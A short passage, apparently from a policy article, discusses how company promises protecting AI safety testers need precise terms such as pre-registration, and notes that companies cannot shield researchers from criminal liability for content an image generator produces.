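Promises from companies would therefore remove the most immediate obstacles, but they have to be precise enough that a company can still stop a criminal who claims to be a researcher, for example by asking testers to register beforehand or use a separate account. A company also cannot exempt anyone from criminal law, so a researcher with full permission to test an image generator could still be prosecuted for the images the generator produces.
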